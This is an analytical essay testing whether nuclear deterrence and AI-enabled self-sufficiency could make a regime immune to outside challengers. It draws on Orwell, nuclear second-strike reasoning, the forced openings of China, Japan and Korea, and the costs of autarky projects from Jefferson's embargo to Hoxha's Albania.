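# Whether AI-Enabled Self-Sufficiency and Nuclear Deterrence Make Regimes Immune to Outside Challengers

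## The claim and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics fear that a government could become immune to outside challengers. Such a government would own nuclear weapons, run its economy on AI labour instead of imports and foreign experts, and guard its borders and computer networks with automated forces. On this view, no foreign power could conquer it, starve it with sanctions or overtake it in any way that mattered. The worry is greatest about dictatorships, because outsiders have ended some of the worst of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long essay on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, uses this example.

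The claim has several parts, and they can fail separately:

1. A nuclear force that can survive an attack rules out conquest, since no state will invade a country that could still destroy the invader's cities.
2. AI labour replaces imports and foreign skills. Machines do the engineering, research and factory work for which the country once relied on foreign suppliers and experts.
3. Automated forces and cyber defence stop attacks that fall short of conquest, such as air raids, sabotage and break-ins to computer networks.
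4. The regime can therefore ignore sanctions and economic rivals.

A country with missile submarines but no chip factories can deter an invasion and still run out of chips, so the conclusion about sanctions and rivals depends on the economic and military premises as well as the nuclear one. The further conclusion that such a regime would last indefinitely also requires the premise, usually unstated, that only outsiders can bring down a regime.

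A regime is the ruling group together with the rules by which it holds power. The ruler is one person within it, and the state is the country's lasting apparatus of territory, law and administration. The Soviet regime survived Stalin's death in 1953. Franco's regime ended within about three years of his death in 1975, but the Spanish state kept its borders and most of its civil servants. The distinction matters especially for the nuclear premise, because missiles can keep invaders off a territory, but whether they also protect the people who govern it depends on who wants to remove those people and how.

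### What nuclear weapons deter

Outsiders can pressure a regime through conquest, coercion, sanctions or competition. Conquest means invading the country and replacing its rulers. Coercion means threatening or hurting the rulers to make them change their conduct, with anything from an ultimatum to an air strike. Sanctions withhold trade, finance or technology. In competition, a rival grows richer and better armed without any hostile act, and the regime loses bargaining power abroad and perhaps the confidence of its own officials.

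Nuclear deterrence mainly protects a state against conquest. To deter is to prevent an act by making the likely punishment worse than the gain. A country that invaded a nuclear-armed state could win every battle and still lose its own cities, so it is deterred from invading. But the threat works only if the weapons survive long enough for someone to fire them. An attacker might therefore try a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a fully successful counterforce strike is nearly impossible because the attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy the silos before they launch. A state that could absorb such an attack and still reply with a devastating one has a second-strike capability.

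Rough arithmetic shows how hard the attacker's task is. Suppose a country keeps 100 warheads on 100 separate launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the attacker destroys the whole force only about 37 per cent of the time. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. A new method of tracking submarines could expose a whole fleet at once, so better AI might undermine deterrence as well as add to a regime's defences.

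Second-strike capability, while it lasts, also protects countries that are behind in AI. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that even a state with a massive lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can, could not fully impose its will on a rival able to retaliate. According to an article in Lawfare, the first country with AGI might be able to beat all others in a conventional war but would still face at least one rival capable of destroying the planet.

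Winter-Levy told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion, intense competition, or even the risk of outright war. A government that answered a trade embargo or a hacked power station with a nuclear strike would invite its own destruction. Few foreigners will find that threat credible, so they can go on imposing embargoes and hacking power stations. Under the immunity claim, AI would protect the regime from the pressures that nuclear weapons do not deter.

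### Autarky and AGI

Autarky is an economy that does without foreign trade, or the policy of moving towards one. A country can be partly autarkic, for example by growing all its own food while importing every machine tool. Sanctions hurt a regime when it needs something that it can neither make nor buy elsewhere, so foreigners would have nothing to withhold from a completely autarkic country. The usual objection is that autarky is expensive, because a country that tries to make everything makes many things in quantities too small to be cheap, and often lacks people who know how to make them. AI labour is proposed mainly as a remedy for this shortage of people.

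How far AI can free a regime from reliance on other countries depends on what the AI can do and at what price. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can perform every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human. The price matters because a machine that designed jet engines at ten times an engineer's wage would free a regime from foreign engineers but leave it poorer than rivals that hired engineers. Countries also import raw materials, and AGI cannot give a country oil or cobalt deposits it lacks. It might find substitutes or make a poor deposit worth mining, but that is more speculative than replacing a consultant or a chip designer.

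The long-lived institution in *AGI and Lock-in* starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, or with the agreement of most of the world's powers, so no serious outside challenger remains. The paper does not argue that an ordinary nuclear-armed state would become immune, and immunity is harder to establish for a regime that still has armed rivals.

### Orwell's unconquerable states

The idea that a ruling group might become unconquerable is much older than the debate about AI. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell asked how hard the new weapon was to make, because he thought a great deal depended on the answer. He argued that, with some exceptions, simple weapons such as the musket had given small nations and ordinary people a chance, while costly ones such as tanks and battleships favoured strong states and despotic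 government. The bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

Orwell expected those countries to agree tacitly never to use the atomic bomb on one another. Two or three superstates would then rule the world between them, each "unconquerable" and in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours. He took the geography from the American writer James Burnham, with three great empires that were self-contained, cut off from the outer world and ruled by self-elected oligarchies. Orwell thought only slow demographic change could upset the balance.

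Four years later, Orwell added the economics in *1984*, through a forbidden book that the hero reads. The novel's three superstates match production to consumption at home and no longer fight over markets, and each is so vast that it finds almost all its raw materials within its own borders. Distance and large populations protect them, as bombs do. Their leaders all plan to ring a rival with bases and fire every rocket at once, so that it cannot retaliate. The forbidden book calls this plan, in effect a counterforce strike, a daydream.

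The rulers in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* already have atomic bombs. AI would add a substitute for size. Oceania draws on the Americas, the British Isles, Australasia and southern Africa, but with enough AI labour, a country of fifty million people might have a comparable range of skills. AI would also remove the novel's one remaining economic motive for war, competition for labour. The superstates fight over territory that contains about a fifth of humanity and work its people as slaves, though according to the forbidden book within the novel, the world economy does not really need them.

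Science has almost died in Orwell's Oceania, because the habit of testing ideas against evidence cannot survive strict regimentation, and farmers plough with horses again. A regime with AI researchers could hope to keep its technology advancing without tolerating many people who think independently. Automated forces would replace the small corps of trained specialists who do the fighting in the novel.

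### Three meanings of "immune"

In the strict sense, immunity means that no foreign state or coalition could end the regime or force it to change by any of the four kinds of pressure. A single way to do so would refute the claim. In a weaker sense, immunity means that the regime faces less risk from outside than a similar regime without the weapons and the AI. Historians can test parts of this comparison against the record of invasions and sanctions. People also use the idea to mean that the regime is free from any need to reform and can rule as badly as it likes without suffering for it. This sense concerns the quality of government more than the regime's survival.

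A regime's survival is easily confused with immunity to outside pressure to reform. A regime might hold off its rivals for a century by copying their factories, promoting competent officials and giving scientists more freedom. Those rivals would have changed it considerably without overthrowing it.

Orwell feared that regimes could become free from any need to reform. In a passage written before *1984* and quoted in a Mais Liberdade essay, he observed that Hitler could falsify history but could not declare that two and two are five, because ballistics requires them to make four. Even that limit, he thought, might disappear in a world of superstates that could not conquer one another. The novel explains that rulers used to respect facts because inefficient nations sooner or later lost wars, but that they can safely indulge illusions once defeat is impossible. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing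 on Econlib, finds this overstated but sees something like it in North Korea, whose nuclear weapons let the Kim family ignore world opinion however backward the country becomes.

Even the rulers of Orwell's superstates, however, have to prevent starvation on an inconvenient scale and stay at the same level of military technique as their rivals. The second is easy only because Orwell assumes that military technique has barely changed in thirty or forty years in all three superstates. That would be a strange assumption about countries racing one another to build better AI. A regime whose rivals keep improving must either keep up, making whatever reforms that requires, or trust its existing missiles to deter opponents with much better technology.

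### Whether regimes fall only to outsiders

Even Orwell's novel gives little support to the unstated premise. Elsewhere in the novel, Orwell lists four ways a ruling group can lose power: conquest from without, a revolt of the masses against inefficient government, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and the loss of its own confidence and will to govern. Only conquest comes from abroad, and according to the forbidden book it is obsolete. The dangers that remain, in the book's account, are ambitious, under-employed people who break away and growing scepticism within the ruling group. *AGI and Lock-in* also includes only one foreign cause among the things that have destabilised states in the past. It lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within.

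How much a regime gains from being safe from outsiders depends on how often each cause of collapse occurs, which a list of causes does not show. Suppose a regime has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to outsiders and a 4 per cent chance of falling to causes at home. If those rates stay constant, it can expect to last about 1/0.05, or 20 years. Removing the outside danger completely raises that to 1/0.04, or 25 years. If the proportions were reversed, the same protection would raise it from 20 years to 100. These numbers are invented, but they show why anyone arguing from "no foreigner can remove them" to "nobody can" first needs historical evidence of how often regimes fall to each cause.

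The dangers also interact. In Orwell's forbidden book, all four causes are usually present to some degree. Foreign money can arm a rebellion, and the sight of richer neighbours can sap officials' faith in their own system. Closing off the outside might therefore make a regime safer at home, but it might also make its rulers more careless. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (May 1946), Orwell blamed Germany's defeat largely on its undemocratic structure, which had made possible the folly of attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting. He also predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratise itself or perish, because slavery was no longer a stable basis for society. Only seven months earlier, his 1945 essay had warned of a "horribly stable" epoch and made no such prediction. The Los Angeles Times, in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), remarked that he was no more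 farsighted than anyone else about what happens when a superstate collapses.

A defender of the immunity claim could appeal to AI again to supply the missing premise. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if machines loyal to the regime did the work of soldiers and police, human supporters could no longer bring it down by mounting a coup or by standing aside while others overthrew it. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about threats from within. It depends on whether rulers can make such machines reliably loyal, which neither a second-strike capability nor a self-sufficient economy affects.

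## Closed states opened by force, 1839 to 1876

In the early nineteenth century, three East Asian governments allowed only narrow, supervised foreign trade. China's Qing dynasty made Western merchants deal with licensed Chinese firms at a single port, Canton. Japan's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, admitted no Western traders except the Dutch, whom they confined to an island at Nagasaki. Korea's Joseon dynasty traded only with China and Japan. By 1876 outside powers had broken all three arrangements. None of these countries was completely self-sufficient, but they are the best-known cases of inward-looking regimes facing much better-armed outsiders, and they show the kind of forced opening that a nuclear arsenal would have to prevent.

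### China and the steamship Nemesis

In 1839 Qing officials confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had brought from India. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade. In the First Opium War that followed, Britain used at least 19,000 troops and 37 ships against a Qing army of about 222,000. An estimated 3,100 Chinese died, while the British lost 87 men in combat and many more to disease.

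The Qing had to guard a long coast with troops who moved on foot, while the British could choose where to land. British ships also carried heavier and more accurate guns than Chinese war junks. In February 1841, a dozen British ships and about 1,000 men attacked the forts at the Bogue, the strait on the river approach to Canton. They captured three forts and 506 guns, with only five men wounded.

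The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer ordered by the East India Company, extended this advantage inland. It was 184 feet long and carried two 32-pounder guns, but needed only six feet of water. Steam let it move against wind and current and tow sailing ships. In March 1841 it went up a back channel to Canton that the Chinese had thought too shallow for foreign ships. In three days its small flotilla took six forts and 105 guns and destroyed nine junks, with three men wounded.

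British victories around Canton did not end the war, because Canton is more than a thousand miles from Beijing. In 1842 the British sailed up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal, which carried grain to the capital, crosses the river. They then prepared to bombard Nanjing. On 29 August the emperor's envoys signed the Treaty of Nanjing. China ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British trade, abolished the Canton merchants' monopoly, agreed to fixed customs duties and promised 21 million silver dollars. The dynasty lost control of its trade policy but kept its throne, army and capital.

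### Japan and Perry's squadron

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy needed far less force. In July 1853 he anchored near the mouth of Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers. The shogun's government, the shogunate, had no ship that could fight them. About a million people in Edo, now Tokyo, depended on rice shipped by sea, so a blockade by even a small squadron could have caused hunger. Perry delivered a letter in which President Millard Fillmore asked for trade, coal and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors. Perry said he would return for an answer.

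Perry returned in February 1854 with a larger squadron and about 1,600 men. In the Treaty of Kanagawa, on 31 March, the shogunate opened the ports of Shimoda and Hakodate to American ships and promised to protect castaways. The American consul, Townsend Harris, obtained a treaty allowing ordinary trade in July 1858, partly by warning that the British and French, who had just won new victories in China, would demand worse terms. The 1858 treaty, which like the first was signed without a battle, opened more ports, fixed import duties and put Americans in Japan under American consular courts.

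Economists who have measured the effect of this trade find that Japan gained from it, but the country's rulers lost power within ten years. The shogun's title meant "general who subdues barbarians," and his ministers had let foreigners in without the emperor's consent. The shogunate could not defend the country without also letting the domains, the territories of semi-independent lords, buy modern weapons, and some of the strongest domains were its old enemies.

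Modern weapons mattered a great deal by then. Lecture material by the University of Tokyo historian Toru Hoya cites trials, reported in a British book of 1899, in which twenty men fired 200 shots at each distance. At 400 yards, smooth-bored muskets hit the target 9 times and the newer Minié rifles 105 times. In 1855 the shogunate had planned to make 10,000 small arms, but foreign rifles soon outclassed the muskets made in Japanese workshops. Satsuma, a southern domain, bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Breech-loading rifles were better still, but Japan could not make them, and Hoya notes that using them meant giving up self-sufficiency in ammunition. Catching up therefore made Japan more dependent on foreign suppliers, at least at first.

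In 1866 the shogunate attacked another domain, Chōshū, and lost to riflemen who scattered and fired from cover. Satsuma and Chōshū then led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and won the civil war that followed.

### Did isolated Japan give up guns?

The AI paper *AGI and Lock-in* gives a more dramatic account of Japanese weapons, citing Jared Diamond's 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. In this account, Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after the American fleet arrived in 1853. The paper uses this as an example of how outsiders can destabilise a state without invading it.

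Most English-language versions of the story that Japan gave up guns go back to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued that the Japanese stopped using them for more than 200 years after 1637. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, reports that Japanese historians reject this account because it contradicts the archives. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. The government mostly restricted who could carry swords in public, to distinguish warriors from everyone else.

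Perrin was right that the shogunate restricted gunmaking and that output fell. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most about 500 a year around 1700. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns came to serve as anything from tools to ceremonial objects, depending on their owners. Neither role gave anyone much reason to improve them. Japanese officials had seen flintlocks by 1643, but according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the older matchlock remained the country's main firearm for more than three centuries.

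The revival of military gunnery also began before Perry. Hoya dates the introduction of Western tactics, with musketeers firing in ranks, to after the Opium War, when the Japanese had learned of China's defeat. So the American fleet sped up a rearmament already under way. The broader point in *AGI and Lock-in* still holds, since fear of outsiders did make Japan rearm. But the corrected history is more relevant to the immunity claim than the myth, because two centuries without a serious war were enough for Japan to fall behind, even without a ruler deciding to abandon a technology.

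### Korea's two successes and its treaty

Korea held out longer, against forces at least as well armed as Perry's. In 1866 its government executed nine French missionaries and many Korean Catholics. A French admiral, Pierre-Gustave Roze, responded by taking seven ships and about 600 men to Ganghwa Island, which guards the river route to Seoul. He captured the island's main town, but Korean troops drove off a French attack on a fortified monastery, wounding about thirty of the attackers. Roze soon left without a treaty or an apology.

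The Americans came to Korea in 1871 with five warships and about 1,200 men, to ask for a treaty and find out what had happened to the *General Sherman*, a merchant ship that Koreans had burned in 1866. After Korean forts fired on their survey boats, about 650 Americans landed on Ganghwa. They took five forts and lost three men, while killing more than 200 defenders, many of whom had matchlocks. The Korean government then refused to negotiate, and the American squadron waited about three weeks and sailed away. The regent, the Daewongun, put up stone tablets across the country declaring that anyone who favoured peace with the foreigners was betraying Korea.

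Japan succeeded four and a half years later. In September 1875 a Japanese gunboat, the *Un'yō*, approached Ganghwa, drew fire from the shore and destroyed a battery. Early in 1876 Japanese envoys arrived with a small squadron and several hundred troops and demanded a treaty, much as Perry had done in Japan. The Treaty of Ganghwa opened Busan and two other ports, let the Japanese survey the coast, and put Japanese residents under Japanese consular courts. It also declared Korea an independent state, which weakened China's claim to be Korea's overlord.

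### Opening a country and ending its regime

All three regimes failed the strict test of immunity, because outsiders forced them to change. The Tokugawa fell 14 years after their first treaty with Perry, the Joseon dynasty 34 years after the Treaty of Ganghwa and the Qing 70 years after the Treaty of Nanjing.

Foreigners directly overthrew only the Korean regime. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. The Tokugawa lost to Japanese rivals armed with imported rifles. The Qing survived the Second Opium War, in which British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860. Britain and France then helped the dynasty fight the Taiping, rebels who had come close to destroying it. The two powers had just won valuable concessions from the Qing and wanted a government that would honour them. Chinese revolutionaries and the dynasty's own generals brought it down in 1912.

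It is hard to say how much the forced openings shortened each regime's rule. The treaties took money from the Qing and damaged their prestige, but the dynasty also faced rapid population growth and widespread corruption. The connection is clearer in Japan, where the treaties gave the shogun's enemies a grievance and access to weapons. Even there, the damage depended on large domains having their own armies.

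### What forced opening required

Four conditions held in China in 1842 and in Japan in 1854. The outsider had a large military advantage, an easy way to deliver force, and a strong enough motive to use it. The target could not retaliate, because no Chinese or Japanese fleet could threaten London or Washington. Steamships made force easy to deliver wherever a capital or its food supply lay near navigable water.

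Korea in 1871 met most of these conditions and still avoided a treaty. The Americans had shown on Ganghwa how large their advantage was, and Korea could not strike back at the United States. But the Americans lacked a good reason to march on Seoul, which would have taken many more men to gain a modest trade. Japan had a stronger motive in 1876. It was close by, wanted influence in Korea before China or Russia could increase theirs, and had many former samurai who were eager for a war. Its military advantage was probably smaller than the American one, since it had begun to build a modern navy only about twenty years earlier.

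Korean politics had also changed. The Daewongun had lost power in 1873, King Gojong's government was more willing to talk, and Chinese officials advised it to settle. Because the outsider's motive and Korea's willingness to resist changed at almost the same time, the case cannot show which mattered more. But it suggests that a weak state can sometimes outlast a stronger one simply by refusing to give in, if the stronger one does not care very much.

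Ethiopia is a better test because the military gap between it and Italy was small. Italy claimed a protectorate over the country under an 1889 treaty whose Italian and Amharic texts differed, and Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, roughly 17,000 troops under Italian command faced an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000, most of whom had firearms. The Italian side lost about 6,000 dead and several thousand prisoners. The Italian government fell, and in October Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

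Menelik had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, so Italy lacked a military advantage. The battlefield was also in the mountains, far from the coast, so Italy could not use its navy and had to haul every shell inland. Ethiopia escaped conquest through trade and skilful diplomacy, which counts against the view that self-sufficiency is what protects a state. But in 1935 Italy attacked again with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand men, and it took Addis Ababa the following May.

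### What a nuclear arsenal would have changed

A nuclear arsenal able to survive an attack completely removes one condition, the target's inability to retaliate. It also changes the attacker's motive. If the Qing could have destroyed London, Britain would hardly have risked the city for five ports and payment for opium, and its fleet would probably never have threatened Nanjing or cut off Beijing's grain. The same reasoning probably applies to the march on Beijing in 1860 and the annexation of Korea. The cases therefore support the part of the immunity claim that concerns conquest and threats to a regime's survival.

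It is more doubtful that nuclear weapons would have helped Japan deter Perry. He brought four ships and a letter, and his first treaty gave the United States little more than the use of two harbours. A nuclear threat over so little would have been as hard to believe as one over a trade embargo, though the weapons might still have made Perry more cautious about anchoring so close to Edo.

The other two conditions would remain. Nuclear weapons do not modernise a country's other forces, and a regime that feels safe behind them may let those forces stagnate, as Japan's matchlocks did. They also do not make it harder for outsiders to carry out smaller attacks, such as raiding a coastal fort or seizing a ship. They would have given the Tokugawa little protection against Satsuma and Chōshū, since a shogun could not have used them on his own country, and foreign merchants could still have sold his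 rivals rifles.

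## Self-sufficiency projects and what they cost, 1807 to the 1990s

A regime that kept foreigners out would still lose the goods they used to sell it. Economists have measured that loss in only a few cases, because countries rarely close or open their borders to trade almost completely. The deliberate projects of Nazi Germany, Franco's Spain, Albania and North Korea are harder to measure, but they lasted longer and show more about what happened to the rulers. A country that stops importing one thing often comes to depend on another import, and its government may stay in power even if the loss of trade ruins its people.

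### Jefferson's embargo

In December 1807 Congress, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. Britain was at war with France, and its navy was seizing American cargoes and forcing sailors into its service. Jefferson wanted to keep American ships out of reach and to hurt Britain enough that it would change its policy. Exports of American goods fell from $48.7 million to $9.4 million in a year. Domestic prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by about 27 per cent, while imported goods became about a third more expensive.

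Irwin (2005) used these price changes to estimate the embargo's cost in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*. He first revalued the trade of 1807 at embargo prices. The $85.1 million of imports that Americans had consumed would have cost about $113 million, while the exports and shipping that had earned them $90.8 million would have brought in only about $66 million. The gap of $47 million overstates the loss, because people could drink less coffee and workshops could make some of the cloth and glass that used to come from Britain. Irwin subtracted $4.6 million for such adjustments and about $9 million for customs revenue and foreign transfers. That left a loss of $33 million, or 4.9 per cent of a national product of $680 million.

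Irwin's arithmetic is right, but some of the inputs are guesses. He had no figures for consumption, assumed that shipping rates fell as far as export prices, and had only mixed evidence on how much production shifted. Other assumptions about these shifts give a loss of 4.2 to 5.5 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Irwin (2001), put the loss at about 8 per cent. Ships already abroad kept bringing goods home through the summer of 1808, so the estimate is for one year without most trade. Permanent autarky might cost more or less.

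### Japan after 1859

Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, studied an economy that opened. They asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53, its last closed years, to afford what trade would have let it consume. They took the goods that Japan actually imported and exported in 1868–75, scaled the quantities down to allow for economic growth, and valued everything at the prices of the closed years. The most that Japan could have gained, as a share of its income, is then

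(imports − exports, both at closed-economy prices) ÷ national income.

This is an upper limit because it ignores the output that Japan gave up when farmers and weavers moved into silk and tea, its main exports. The limit came to about 0.22 ryō (a Japanese gold coin) per person. Japan's income in those years isn't known exactly, but plausible figures run from 2.4 to 4.1 ryō per person, which puts the limit at 5.4 to 9.1 per cent of income. Bernhofen and Brown concluded that the gain was at most 8 or 9 per cent.

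Nearly two-thirds of the 0.22 ryō came from woollens and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its gunmaking had stagnated, so Bernhofen and Brown had to estimate the value of these goods while the country was closed from the few that Dutch and Chinese ships brought in.

Their figure also leaves out the gain from learning foreign techniques, since Japan imported almost no Western machinery before the mid-1870s. Bernhofen and Brown rejected an earlier estimate by the economist J. Richard Huber, which put the benefit of opening as high as 65 per cent, partly because his period ran into the years when the machinery began to arrive. But they thought the long-run effects of trade were probably much larger than the ones they had measured. Between the 1780s and 1840, inventions elsewhere had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters, while the Japanese still spun by hand. A regime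 worried about better-armed rivals should probably fear missing such advances more than losing 8 per cent in a single year.

### The Gaza blockade

Israel and Egypt closed the Gaza Strip to most trade from September 2007 to June 2010, after the Islamist movement Hamas took control there. Gaza's exports fell from about $53 million a year to $0.6 million, and its imports other than energy fell by almost three-quarters. *When trade stops* (Etkes and Zimring, 2014) draws on much better data than anyone has for the nineteenth century. It uses household spending surveys from 2006 and 2009 to compare Gaza with the West Bank, where prices and consumption had followed nearly the same path before the blockade.

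The estimated loss is the gap between the two territories in 2009 minus any gap that already existed in 2006. It came to between 14 and 27 per cent of what a Gazan household had spent before the blockade. The higher figure is the extra money a household would have needed to buy exactly what it used to buy, which overstates the loss because people switch to cheaper goods. The lower figure understates the loss. A standard trade formula would have predicted a loss of at most 10.1 per cent.

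Etkes and Zimring traced much of the loss to Gaza's manufacturing. Output per worker fell by 36 per cent in manufacturing, because factories could not get foreign materials, but hardly at all in services. Manufacturing employment fell by a third. Gazans also kept up their consumption by investing about 80 per cent less, and the harm from that would appear only later.

The West Bank is a good but imperfect comparison. Foreign donors gave its government much more money after it split from Hamas, so the comparison may overstate how much Gaza lost from the blockade alone. But Gaza would have been poorer still without the smuggling tunnels and the food and fuel that Israel let through.

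The estimates for America, Japan and Gaza measure slightly different things, so any ranking is approximate. Still, it makes sense that Gaza lost the most, because it had only about 1.35 million people and its imports before the blockade equalled more than a third of its spending. The United States of 1807 could feed itself, and its imports for home use were only about an eighth of national product.

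Larger economic losses did not always do more political damage. Jefferson's embargo caused the smallest loss of the closures, yet his party gave it up after 14 months without any concession from Britain. House Republicans had voted 82 to 19 to impose it, but in February 1809, with New Englanders talking of secession, they voted 59 to 33 against keeping it. Hamas kept power through a loss about three times as large, even on the lowest estimate. According to *Human Security and Humanitarian Trends in Gaza* (2018), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, the blockade crippled private business and tightened Hamas's hold on the economy, while tunnel trade brought in money for its government and fighters.

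### Germany's Four Year Plan

The Nazi government wanted self-sufficiency so that it could fight a war. Britain's blockade had starved Germany of food and raw materials in the First World War, and in the 1930s the country lacked the foreign currency to pay for both food and rearmament. In August 1936 Hitler ordered complete self-sufficiency wherever feasible (Hitler 1936, *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky*). He wanted Germany to finish building up its fuel production within 18 months and to make synthetic rubber on a large scale. He also wanted steelmakers to use German ore with 26 per cent iron, though by his own figures Swedish ore had 45 per cent. The Four Year Plan, under Hermann Göring, followed that autumn.

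Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and its chemists already knew how to turn coal into oil. Friedrich Bergius developed the main process, which uses a catalyst and forces hydrogen into coal or tar at 400 to 600 °C and 200 to 700 times normal air pressure. The Fischer–Tropsch process, which South Africa later relied on, turns coal into gas and then turns the gas into liquid fuel. Both processes needed huge plants and a lot of steel.

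Germany's synthetic fuel plants also needed protection from cheaper imports. Germany had already raised its duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 marks a tonne in 1930, according to GlobalSpec's *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*. By December 1936 the duty on ordinary petrol was 270.90 marks, according to Krammer's *Fueling the Third Reich* (1978). That was about 30 American cents a gallon, several times the price of petrol at Gulf of Mexico ports. The government also guaranteed the chemical company I. G. Farben a price and a market for ten years. GlobalSpec's text suggests that the synthetic fuel industry might have collapsed without the Nazi government.

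Hitler called the cost irrelevant, arguing that expensive German tyres were better than cheap foreign ones the country had no foreign currency to buy. The argument had some merit, because when a government cannot get more foreign currency, an import effectively costs it more than the world price. But the coal, steel and labour that went into synthetic fuel could also have been used for other things, including weapons and goods for export.

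Germany never got close to self-sufficiency in oil. In 1938 it imported more than 60 per cent of its oil from overseas, and synthetic plants supplied only about a fifth. Even the planners aimed for less than the slogans promised. The British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Interrogation of Dr. Butefisch at the Ministry of Fuel & Power* (1946) records Heinrich Bütefisch, a director of I. G. Farben, saying that the aim had been to make half of Germany's oil synthetically. Germany did better with rubber, and by the middle of the war it was making most of what it used.

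The plan mostly moved Germany's dependence elsewhere. The process for turning coal into petrol was German, but I. G. Farben relied on Standard Oil of New Jersey for some other techniques, including a better way of making ammonia for explosives. I. G. Farben itself said that Germany could make tetraethyl lead, an essential additive in aviation fuel, only because Americans had built the plants shortly before the war. Romania became the main foreign source of oil once the war cut off shipments from overseas, and Sweden went on supplying millions of tonnes of iron ore a year. The historian Richard Evans notes in *Autarky* that south-eastern Europe's share of German imports rose from 7.5 per cent in 1928 to 22 per cent in 1938. The shift still helped Germany, because these suppliers were harder for Britain to blockade and Germany could bully or occupy them.

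The synthetic plants protected Germany's fuel supply from blockade but left it vulnerable to bombing, because they were large and impossible to hide. By early 1944 there were 25 of them, making about 124,000 barrels a day, less than 3 per cent of American oil production. American bombers began attacking them systematically in May, and output of aviation petrol fell from about 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000 in September.

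Some historians argue that the pursuit of autarky drove Germany to conquest, and the 1936 memorandum partly supports them. Hitler wrote that Germany could not feed itself, could not greatly raise its harvests and was unlikely to sell much more abroad. He concluded that making substitutes at home could only ease the shortage for a while and that the lasting answer was to take more land. But he had wanted land in eastern Europe since the 1920s, long before the currency shortages of 1936, so autarky looks more like preparation for a war he already intended than its original cause. In December 1936, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Göring told industrialists that Germany was already at war except for the shooting. The shortages do seem to have made the regime more impatient, and cutting imports had caused bottlenecks in rearmament. Germany's conquests, which were supposed to make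 it secure, united against it the coalition that destroyed the regime.

### Spain and Albania

Franco's Spain tried autarky with fewer resources and no comparable plan of conquest. After winning the civil war in 1939, his government rationed foreign currency, licensed imports, fixed farm prices and set up a state holding company to replace imports with domestic production. In 1940 it backed an Austrian swindler who claimed to make petrol from water and plant extracts. Farmers lacked fertiliser and hid wheat from officials who paid too little for it. Perhaps 200,000 people died of hunger and related diseases in the early 1940s, and income per person did not regain its pre-war level until about 1954.

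Autarky was only one cause. The civil war had wrecked railways and killed hundreds of thousands, the world war disrupted trade, and the Western allies excluded Spain from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. But Spain recovered much more slowly than most of western Europe, and controls that discouraged exports left it short of the foreign currency it needed to buy oil, cotton and machinery. Argentine wheat on credit, and then American aid in return for military bases, helped the government carry on.

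By the middle of 1959 Spain had nearly run out of foreign reserves. Franco reluctantly accepted a stabilisation plan, backed by foreign loans, that devalued the peseta from 42 to 60 to the dollar, loosened import controls and invited foreign investment. The economy then grew by about 7 per cent a year until the mid-1970s. Franco held power until he died in 1975, but he had to abandon autarky to save his regime.

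Albania went further under its communist ruler, Enver Hoxha, who quarrelled in turn with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and China, each of which had been his main source of aid. The 1976 constitution forbade the government to borrow from capitalist or "revisionist" countries, and China cut off its aid in 1978. Albania still exported chromium, oil and electricity, but it could import only what those exports paid for. Its Chinese and Soviet machinery wore out and was hard to replace. In the second half of the 1980s output hardly grew, while the population rose by about 2 per cent a year.

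The regime lasted more than a decade like this and survived Hoxha's death in 1985. It fell after communist governments had collapsed across eastern Europe. In July 1990 thousands of Albanians climbed into foreign embassies to get out of the country, and in December student protests led Hoxha's successor, Ramiz Alia, to allow other parties. The communists won an election in 1991, lost control of the government after a general strike, and were out of power by the spring of 1992. No foreign army was involved. Economic failure clearly weakened the regime, but the economy had been failing for years, and the example of its neighbours probably explains why the regime fell when it did.

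### Juche and the North Korean famine

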